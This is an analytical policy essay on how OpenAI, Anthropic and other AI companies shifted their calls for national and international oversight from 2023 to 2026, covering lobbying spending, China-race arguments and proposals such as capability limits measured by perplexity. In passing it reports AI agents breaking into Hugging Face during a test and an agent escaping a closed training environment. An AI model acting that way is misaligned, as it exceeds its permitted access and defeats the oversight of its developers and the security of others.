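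A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and "strong public buy-in." More than 70,000 people have signed, including, according to the institute, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the six companies' chief executives signed.

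The statement would ban *developing* superintelligence before scientists knew how to control it. In its post two weeks later, OpenAI said only that nobody should *deploy* it before that point, which would leave a company free to build such a system and keep studying it internally. If the main danger is that a system might escape or deceive its developers, a rule about deployment could take effect too late.

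These signatures show that some of the people building the most advanced systems wanted stricter international limits than their employers would request, and that the companies tolerated public disagreement on the subject. They are weak evidence about company policy. A chief executive's signature would have been stronger evidence, but Amodei did not sign a similar document until July 2026, when he and senior scientists at rival companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

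### China's offer

On 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. According to Reuters (2025), he said that AI governance was too fragmented and countries should coordinate to form a globally recognised framework. China wanted the organisation to be based in Shanghai and to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

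None of the American frontier companies appears to have answered publicly. The closest to an American industry representative was Eric Schmidt, who had left Google years earlier and could not speak for it. At the opening ceremony, he called for international cooperation on AI safety and values, according to TechNode (2025).

The companies' silence is weak evidence of a retreat, because Li was addressing governments and his announcement did not include the inspections or limits on developers that OpenAI had asked for in 2023. An American company that endorsed a Chinese-led organisation would also have angered its own government, whose new plan included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The silence matters most for OpenAI, because Altman had recommended dialogue with China as recently as July 2024. If OpenAI still wanted that dialogue, it could have said so without supporting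 the new organisation.

China went ahead without them, and in July 2026 it signed an agreement with 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, to establish the organisation (Fortune, 2026).

### Where the word "retreat" fits

"Retreat" describes OpenAI best. Of the six companies, only OpenAI proposed a powerful international inspectorate in 2023, and it did not renew the proposal in 2025, even when it discussed superintelligence again in November. The word also fits Microsoft, but mainly for domestic policy, since national regulators would have issued the licences it supported in 2023.

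The term "retreat" fits the other companies less well. Google had never proposed an international regulator, so its opposition to checkpoints hardened an existing position, and Hassabis became more specific about international institutions in early 2025. Anthropic weakened some of its domestic requests, but internationally it had only ever supported a scientific panel without powers. Meta and xAI had not previously called for international oversight.

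Whether a call for oversight survived depended as much on the kind of oversight as on the company. Shared standards, scientific reports and cooperation between safety institutes kept broad support throughout 2025, probably because none of them can stop a company from releasing a model. The companies stopped asking for powers that could block a release. The EU's AI Act, which most of the companies accepted without having asked for it, still included such powers, and some of the companies' employees called for them in appeals that the companies did not sign.

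## Why did the message change?

No single cause explains the change. OpenAI's message began to change in mid-2024, before Trump's election and before DeepSeek released R1, so neither event can have started it. The new administration probably did make the companies more cautious about asking for rules in early 2025. OpenAI's leaders may have lost faith in regulation, or they may have been protecting their business, and the public record fits both explanations.

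### What each explanation predicts

The people involved give different reasons. Lehane blamed competition with China and the burden of state laws. Altman says he learned more about how the world works, and that Congress never passed the framework he expected. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, thinks the political mood in Washington changed and now doubts that Altman ever meant what he said. Other possible reasons are a lower estimate of the danger and OpenAI's need for electricity, permits and government contracts. Each explanation implies when the companies would have changed their message and which of them would have changed it most.

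| Explanation | When the change should have come | Which companies should have changed most |
|---|---|---|
| A new government hostile to regulation | After the November 2024 election | All of them, whatever they had wanted before |
| Fear of China after DeepSeek | After 20 January 2025 | Those most worried about China |
| Permits, power and contracts | As building plans grew | Those that needed most from Washington |
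| The growth of state bills | From early 2024 | All of them, but only on state laws |
| No government built the agency | Gradually after 2023 | Those that had asked for one, with regret rather than hostility |
| A changed view of the risks | When reassuring evidence appeared | Those that lowered their estimates |
| The 2023 calls were tactical | Whenever binding rules came close | Those that had asked for most |

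Several of these could be true at once, and an explanation that fails for OpenAI may still work for another company.

### A government that disliked regulation

Marcus (2025) wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that Washington seemed "entirely different" by May 2025. Officials who had publicly expressed worry about AI in 2023 were playing down its risks, and Congress was trying to stop the states from regulating it.

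The change of administration can't explain how OpenAI's change began. Joe Biden was still president when Altman wrote that there was "no third option" between democratic and authoritarian AI, and when OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. Talk of a race with China also began before Trump returned to office. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, though he also asked for safeguards. At the Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Cruz and the Democrat Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China, so a company that talked this way was pleasing both parties. The Trump administration's contribution was to make requests for regulation look suspicious, as Vance did in Paris.

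The explanation fits early 2025 better, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic. Its request for transparency about safety plans softened from "enforce" in Paris to "encourage" in its March filing. DeepSeek's R1 was out before both statements, and Anthropic had not become less worried about AI between them, so the most likely reason for the softer verb is that the company was now writing to the White House. OpenAI's January Blueprint, which appeared after the election, also fits, although OpenAI was already moving in that direction.

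### DeepSeek and the race story

Fear of DeepSeek doesn't fit the timing of the change, for the same reason. It also doesn't fit the differences between companies. Among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three developers whose March 2025 filings are public in full detail here, Anthropic wanted both the tightest controls on chips for China and the most government testing. A company can evidently fear China without wanting less oversight.

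R1 might also have changed minds by casting doubt on the 2023 proposals' assumption that dangerous AI would need huge quantities of scarce chips, which inspectors could find. A Chinese company with limited access to the best chips had now come close to the frontier. This would have been a respectable reason to give up on an inspectorate, but OpenAI did not offer it in its March filing.

Some researchers doubt that the race is real. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge University, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the story are in the West, and that many of them stand to gain from it through investment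 and looser rules. He thought there was a race to AGI, but mainly among American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which also draws on his work, adds that China might feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces the China argument through newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. It cites a June 2023 essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. The essay appeared within weeks of Altman's first Senate testimony, so part of the industry was using China as an argument against regulation from the start, and OpenAI joined it later.

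This research relies on public statements, so it can show who told the story and who profited, but not whether they believed it. An executive can sincerely hold a belief that benefits them. The word "fiction" is also stronger than the evidence supports. *The three main doctrines* itself cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. China clearly treats AI as a strategic technology, even if its government was not trying to reach superintelligence first.

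### The companies' best argument

In March 2025 Lehane wanted to cancel out any benefit China might get from American companies "having to comply with overly burdensome state laws," according to *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025). The same reasoning applies to federal rules, and it is stronger than lobbyists' frequent use of it might suggest.

If the United States required a licence for the most capable models and the review took six months, a Chinese developer less than six months behind could release an equivalent model first and let anyone download it. No American regulator could recall it. Customers abroad would switch, and so would many at home. The licensed model might be safer, but much of the world would be using the other one, and the American developer would have less money to build its next model. After this happened a few times,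 the leading companies would no longer be American. Altman's hope in 2023 that the United States could set standards for the world depended on its power over the leading companies. On this view, a government that wants good global rules should first protect its lead, then use it to negotiate.

The argument is a good one against slow, expensive rules that bind only one side. It has little force against requirements to publish a safety plan or report a serious accident, because these take a large company very little time and would not let a Chinese rival overtake it.

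The usual reply is that the argument supports an agreement that includes China. If the harm comes from binding only one competitor, binding both removes it, as Altman's 2023 testimony implied. The companies' conclusion follows only if an agreement with China is impossible or would take too long, and OpenAI did not try to show either in its March filing. Waiting for a secure lead is also a problem, because any rule looks too risky while the lead is narrow, but a wider lead gives China more reason to fear that a treaty would keep it in second place.

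Whether China would agree to international oversight is uncertain. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects public statements from both countries. Chinese officials worry about AI producing "unhealthy" or "illegal" information, which gives little basis for a treaty with the United States. But a national standards committee has also told providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, has compared AI to nuclear technology. Such quotations can show that influential people in China share some of the worry about extreme risks, but not that the government would let inspectors into its data centres.

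The US and Chinese governments would not need to trust each other to make an agreement. States accept nuclear inspections because they don't trust each other. The companies could not have made China sign an agreement, but they could have asked the US government to seek one. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI did ask it to coordinate bans on Huawei's chips.

### Power and permits

OpenAI's building plans fit the timing of the change better than DeepSeek does. Altman was already calling for many more data centres and power plants in July 2024, and the Stargate project, announced at the White House in January 2025, made OpenAI dependent on quick permits and plentiful electricity. Meyer saw "no small degree of chutzpah" in OpenAI's March request for an easier route to government contracts.

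A frontier company has much to lose if the government turns against it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, whose models went offline while it hurried to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI had to delay its latest model that summer because of the government. These events came too late to influence anyone in 2025, but a well-advised company would have known then that the government had such powers.

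The weakness of this explanation is that all the companies needed electricity, yet their positions on oversight differed. Google, Microsoft and Meta were building on a similar scale, but they had never had a plan for an international inspectorate, so they had none to abandon. Anthropic also asked for faster permits but still wanted testing rules. Dependence on Washington made it riskier to ask for regulation, but companies evidently disagreed about whether the risk was worth taking.

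### State bills and the missing agency

Meyer cites the R Street Institute's count of 741 AI bills pending in state legislatures in early March 2025. Many overlapped. Texas and California, for example, were both considering bills on discrimination by AI. The timing is consistent with state legislation having prompted the change in message, since OpenAI's preference for federal rules became prominent just as California's SB 1047 neared a vote.

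State bills explain the demand for preemption well, but they give a company no reason to stop wanting an international agency for superintelligence. If anything, a developer tired of dealing with many regulators should find one strong regulator more attractive, though OpenAI wanted a single regulator that would regulate lightly.

Altman's complaint that Congress never acted has more to do with the 2023 proposals. Two years after the first hearing, there was still no national or international AI agency, as Marcus also pointed out, and a company can't keep asking forever for something nobody will build. But a company that gave up for this reason would have sounded disappointed. Hassabis did in June 2025, but Altman did not when he told Cruz a month earlier that heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous." The explanation is also partly circular, since companies' opposition to bills like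 SB 1047 was one reason governments built so little.

### Did they become less worried?

There is little sign that OpenAI had come to think advanced AI was safer than it feared in 2023, which would have been a good reason to withdraw its proposal. OpenAI's November 2025 post and Anthropic's March filing both described dangers that were growing or getting closer.

Altman may instead have changed his mind about regulation, as he suggested to the Senate in May 2025. By then he had seen Europe write a long and complicated law and California come close to enacting another, and either could reasonably have discouraged him. But he didn't give an example, so nobody outside the company can check whether experience changed his mind or was just a convenient explanation.

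### The charge of insincerity

The most damaging evidence about 2023 comes from documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on them to show that OpenAI had privately sought lighter rules in the EU's AI Act.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that the law would class general-purpose systems as "high risk," which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. That September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper. It argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was "not a high-risk system" in itself, although customers might use it for risky purposes. The company wanted legislators to:

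- drop an amendment that would have made AI high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work;
- let developers update a system quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first;
- exempt some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high risk. It gave the developers of powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. OpenAI told Time it had supported this approach. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summarised OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate."

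OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. It said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and had commented on the draft based on that experience. It added that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then and that the company supported the EU's goal of making sure AI tools were built, deployed and used safely.

Marcus wrote that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European law even as Altman was telling Congress he supported regulation. The dates weaken this charge a little, because OpenAI made its detailed requests eight months before he testified. The requests also concerned GPT-3, which was far below the level at which Altman wanted licences. And the outcome doesn't prove that OpenAI's lobbying worked, because Google and Microsoft were lobbying for much the same thing. But Altman did say in London in May 2023 that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe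 if it couldn't comply with the law, though he soon withdrew the remark.

The charge that the 2023 requests were tactical is weaker in its usual form, which is that OpenAI wanted rules its smaller competitors could not afford. OpenAI stopped asking for a licence requirement, even though one that kept competitors out would have been worth more in 2025, when more developers were close behind, than in 2023. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades and have more often exploited existing rules.

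It is more plausible that OpenAI supported strict rules for distant systems partly because this made it look responsible while it resisted rules for its current products. That would explain the lobbying in Brussels, the exemptions in the founders' 2023 post, and the opposition to SB 1047. But someone who sincerely believed that GPT-4 was harmless and superintelligence was dangerous would also have wanted to regulate only superintelligence. A sincere believer, however, would have become more insistent as the technology advanced. OpenAI became quieter in early 2025 and then partly returned to the subject in November, which counts against complete sincerity but falls far short of proving that its earlier support was a deception.

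Research on corporate influence gives the charge some general support. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts were mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They named agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers think about, in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Altman's tour of world capitals in 2023 could count as agenda-setting. But the sample is small, the results are opinions about the industry, and they can't show what Altman was thinking.

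*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how companies can influence policy without deceit. Policymakers know that they don't understand a fast-moving technology, so they ask the experts, most of whom work for the companies. OpenAI's answer to Time, that officials had asked for its views, fairly describes this process.

### What the companies spent

American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) and, for Anthropic and OpenAI's 2024 total, from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* for Meta and OpenAI, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* for Google and Microsoft, and Axios for Anthropic. The figures for the second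 quarter of 2026 also come from Axios.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.2 million | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Google | $12.0 million | $12.1 million | $13.1 million | $3.6 million |
| Microsoft | $9.0 million | $9.5 million | $9.4 million | $2.7 million |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |
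| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | $3.1 million | nearly $2 million |

These totals are approximate because analysts count a company's filings differently. Issue One, which campaigns for political reform, puts the 2025 spending of Google's parent company at $16.6 million and Microsoft's at $10.1 million. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) also dates Anthropic's first lobbying to March 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 figure. None of these sources lists xAI separately. The social network X, which xAI bought in March 2025, spent $720,000 in each of 2024 and 2025.

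OpenAI's lobbying spending rose almost sevenfold in 2024, before Trump took office, though it had hired its first federal lobbyists only in November 2023. This timing fits explanations that start in 2024 better than those that start with DeepSeek or the new president. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in 2025 and overtook OpenAI's, so a growing lobbying budget doesn't show whether a company wants more or less regulation. Both companies' spending kept growing in 2026. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

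The subjects of the lobbying are a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, while OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. That fits the view that OpenAI's plans to build infrastructure influenced its politics. But companies don't have to disclose which side they took, and these filings date from more than a year after the change they might explain. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta remained the biggest spender among the large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million. Meta's totals are even less informative about AI, since much of its lobbying concerns child safety and privacy.

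Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI.

Federal disclosures leave out lobbying in Brussels and state capitals, as well as most campaign money. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to the political fund Public First Action, about 13 times its federal lobbying budget for 2025. The donation contradicts a claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*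 (2026), which quotes him, acknowledges that some companies favour more oversight.

### Anthropic under the same pressures

Anthropic is the closest comparison to OpenAI. In 2025 it dealt with the same president and Congress, feared the same Chinese competitors, needed the same chips and electricity, and faced the same state bills. Yet it argued that states should be free to regulate until Congress acted, endorsed California's SB 53, and was willing to accept mandatory testing. These outside pressures therefore did not force a company to ask for as little regulation as OpenAI did.

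Anthropic's requests also became weaker between 2023 and March 2025. The simplest reading is that common pressures pushed all the companies in the same direction, and that how far each one went depended on its own circumstances, perhaps its founders' beliefs, its customers, or its relationship with the White House. OpenAI's Sam Altman, for example, had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei had no equivalent deal to protect.

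The comparison is limited because Anthropic never proposed an international inspectorate, so nobody can know whether it would have kept asking for one in 2025. Its requests for rules may also serve its own interests. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Lewis, a former American diplomat, told the New York Post in Earle's report. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published in the Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) accused big business of being "the father of the regulations." People made the same complaint about Altman in 2023. If critics can use self-interest to explain both a company's support for regulation and its opposition to it, they need further evidence before either explanation means much.

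### What only internal documents could settle

The remaining explanations cover different parts of the change. State bills explain the push for preemption, and the new administration explains much of the softening in early 2025, at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Neither explains OpenAI's shift in 2024. That leaves three possibilities: OpenAI needed the government's help to build, its leaders had come to distrust regulation, or they had never wanted rules that would apply soon. Outsiders can't tell which of these is right, because any of them, alone or combined, would lead a company to resist rules that would apply soon, speak warmly of American leadership and say less about inspectors.

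Drafts, emails and board papers could help distinguish between these explanations. If an early draft of OpenAI's March 2025 filing had proposed an international inspectorate, and someone had deleted it because the White House would dislike it, that would suggest political caution. A 2023 email saying that the inspectorate was safe to support because it was a remote prospect would suggest the earlier calls were tactical. A journalist was able to request the revealing Brussels documents under European law. The American freedom of information law covers federal agencies but not Congress, where much of the lobbying took place.

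Another, simpler test of whether a company kept quiet mainly to avoid offending the White House is whether it spoke up again once the White House began to take an interest in safety in the spring of 2026.

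## Did the companies return to international oversight in 2026?

The companies partly returned to international oversight in 2026. In June OpenAI again called for an international organisation, this time one that could help the world slow AI development, and in September Altman made his case to the UN Security Council. But OpenAI wrote that the global standards it wanted would not be licences, and it did not propose an inspector with the right to demand access. Anthropic, which had never asked for an international inspectorate, wanted some coordination with China and an American law that would let the government block dangerous models.

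### From New Delhi to the G7

Altman returned to the subject in February, when he said in a speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI. He didn't present a plan, and he left open who would inspect, what the body could enforce and whether China would join. He spoke months before the White House began to take more interest in safety that spring, so he can't have been trying to please it.

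OpenAI made a more considered proposal on 8 June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that there should "ultimately be an international organization" to help coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed," so that safety work could keep up.

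The proposal takes up one paragraph of a long post, and their reasoning matters more. They wanted cooperation because the pressures of "commercial and national competition are hard to escape." In its March 2025 filing, OpenAI had treated competition with China as a reason for American companies to have fewer rules. Fifteen months later it was presenting competition as a problem for an international body to solve, a position close to the one Altman had given the Senate in 2023.

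Altman and Pachocki did not say which states would belong to the organisation, who would inspect developers or what would happen to one that refused to slow down. They did not mention China, though a slowdown by "the world" would have to include it. They also described an organisation that would make a slowdown possible, which is weaker than one that could order it. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that the idea fits poorly with other goals in the same post, including an automated AI researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. It adds that Anthropic had called a few days earlier for the option of a pause.

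That month, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met world leaders at the G7 summit in France and discussed common standards for advanced models. Altman described his own plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. It would set standards, analyse AI's abilities and risks, and share the technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules." He thought it could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs," and gave aviation safety, financial standards and the IAEA as models.

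The forum could enforce its rules only by withholding the technology. This could work well on countries without a frontier developer, which are also the ones that pose the least danger. Brazil, for example, would have a reason to adopt the forum's standards if it wanted the best American models for its hospitals. But withholding models would have little effect on a company like DeepSeek, which builds its own, and none on OpenAI, which can't lose access to a product it owns.

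In its March 2025 filing, OpenAI proposed giving countries access to chips if they kept them away from China. In July 2026 the condition was that countries follow the forum's rules, which is much closer to what Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023. It is unclear whether China could qualify. Altman wanted America to lead, but the IAEA, one of his models for the forum, included the Soviet Union from the start.

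SiliconANGLE called enforcement "the open question," because developers train models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. It also cited analysts at Brookings, who advised the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if governments could enforce them. OpenAI's founders had offered a partial answer in 2023, when they suggested tracking computing power and energy use.

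### A more urgent summer

Developers were meanwhile giving AI a larger share of their own research. In the extreme form, which they call recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and each generation speeds up the next. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

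The US government had also begun to supervise releases more directly. In June it imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, and OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. Altman had told Cruz in May 2025 that heavy-handed prior approval would be disastrous, but a year later OpenAI was accepting a form of prior approval with no published standard. A company in that position has a practical reason to want agreed rules, regardless of its views on catastrophic risk.

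By September several industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, according to *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026), a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that laboratories could not deal with the risks alone and needed common safety standards, according to Outlook Business's *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

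### Standards without licences

OpenAI published its most detailed proposal of the year on 21 September. In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models, including for RSI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes how this would work. The standards would come from CAISI, the American testing centre, together with national industry bodies, and would build on the existing network of safety institutes. They could cover:

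- how to measure progress towards RSI, including how much research AI does on its own inside a company;
- which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

These are useful things to agree on. Suppose one company counts an experiment as autonomous only if AI chose the question, ran the test and interpreted the result, while another counts any experiment that AI ran overnight. The second company might report a far higher share of autonomous research even if both work the same way. Governments could not set a limit on such research, or tell who had exceeded it, until everyone used the same definition.

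But OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements," and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. This is the clearest evidence against a full return to the requests of 2023. OpenAI had been silent about such powers in March 2025, but in September 2026 it told governments that its standards should not be read as a request for them.

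OpenAI compared its plan to aviation and financial stability, where countries share standards without giving up national authority. The comparison omits that those international standards work because national governments enforce them, often by requiring approval, such as certificates for aircraft and licences for banks. OpenAI did not want its standards to require that kind of approval.

On a more generous reading, common measurements could be the start of the sequence the founders had expected, in which voluntary steps and national laws would come before the international authority. But OpenAI did not describe the later steps, which makes this reading harder to accept.

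Two days later, Altman addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would remain under human control. This is stricter than OpenAI's position in November 2025, when the company objected only to *deploying* superintelligence that nobody could control.

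Altman asked for common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, for rapid reporting of incidents, and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators. Verification was the closest he came to proposing inspections. In Stanciuc's account, he did not say whether one country could send people into another's laboratories, or what the Council should do about a developer that broke the standards. China and the United States are both permanent members of the Council, and either could block a binding resolution.

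The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October Altman also told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs," meaning it disables its rivals' chips. That would stop a race without a treaty, but the firm would answer to nobody. An account of a private meeting is weaker evidence of company policy than OpenAI's published proposals, and discussing an option with employees does not mean endorsing it.

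### The limit proposed in November

On 30 November, OpenAI returned to an idea from 2023 when Altman and Brockman proposed, in *People must remain in control of the future*, that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

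The founders' 2023 plan had included a limit on the yearly growth of capability, but no unit for measuring it. OpenAI now suggested one, called perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier along with the company's own scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test passage, the model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

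perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the passage and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct word at position i. If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Perplexity is a single number that improves fairly steadily as models get better, so a threshold based on it could be precise. But a company could easily game it by training its model on the test passage, and scores from models that divide words differently need adjusting before anyone can compare them. Perplexity also does not show what a model can do with tools, or as one of a thousand copies working together. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next word for years, so the score does not by itself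 show how far a model exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI seems to have recognised some of these problems, since it wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. The lack of an independent checker is a particular problem because a fair perplexity test needs one to keep the passage secret and run the model on it. They wrote that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the commitment, which in principle includes Chinese ones, but Constantin reports no plan for bringing them in. Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023 OpenAI had also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds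 for AI, and had admitted that it did not yet know how to design a process for this.

The same article reports OpenAI's argument that cautious laboratories would fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI wrote that it had stopped work on its strongest models for a time, "at a real competitive cost," after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment in September. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about a technology he was in a position to slow down. The pause partly answers that criticism. It shows that OpenAI could stop for a while on its own, and why a company that does so would want its rivals bound by the same rule.

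### Anthropic asks for more than before

Anthropic's position changed more than OpenAI's in 2026, but mostly on domestic policy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from earlier in the year, Amodei argued that it was time to go beyond transparency. He wanted every model above a threshold of computing power to be independently tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

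This is effectively a licence, and it is stronger than anything Anthropic requested in 2025, when it made compulsory testing depend on further evidence. Amodei explained that nobody had known in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real ones. The explanation is credible because he had already suggested in his August 2024 letter about SB 1047 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two or three years, and he asked for them about two years later.

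Internationally, he proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would coordinate their rules on dangerous models, share chips and chipmaking equipment, and deny both to adversaries. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no inspection body. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

In September Amodei added a plan for "pacing the frontier," by which he meant slowing the growth of capability enough for safety work to keep up. It has three steps:

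- Companies give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

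The evaluators matter most for international oversight, because an agreement about speed means little unless someone can see what a company is doing. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Regulators have the right to do this, but Anthropic invited its evaluators and could in principle ask them to leave. Their work would become true inspection if governments required it, as Amodei wanted. He did not explain how anyone would place evaluators inside a Chinese laboratory.

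Limits agreed among companies may also break antitrust law, because competitors would be jointly deciding to delay better products. This is presumably why Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. OpenAI's November plan for limits agreed by laboratories would face the same difficulty, so it would involve governments even if OpenAI wanted companies to take the lead.

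On the same day as OpenAI's post, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full RSI, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic itself adopted only 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, chiefly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, treated the delay as the main news.

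The gap between a 14-day wait and a 60-day one is a fair measure of how much a company will do alone. Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI and Google during a wait that did not apply to them, and a law that applied to all three would remove that disadvantage. Investors did not seem alarmed by the shorter wait. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, although one morning's prices are weak evidence.

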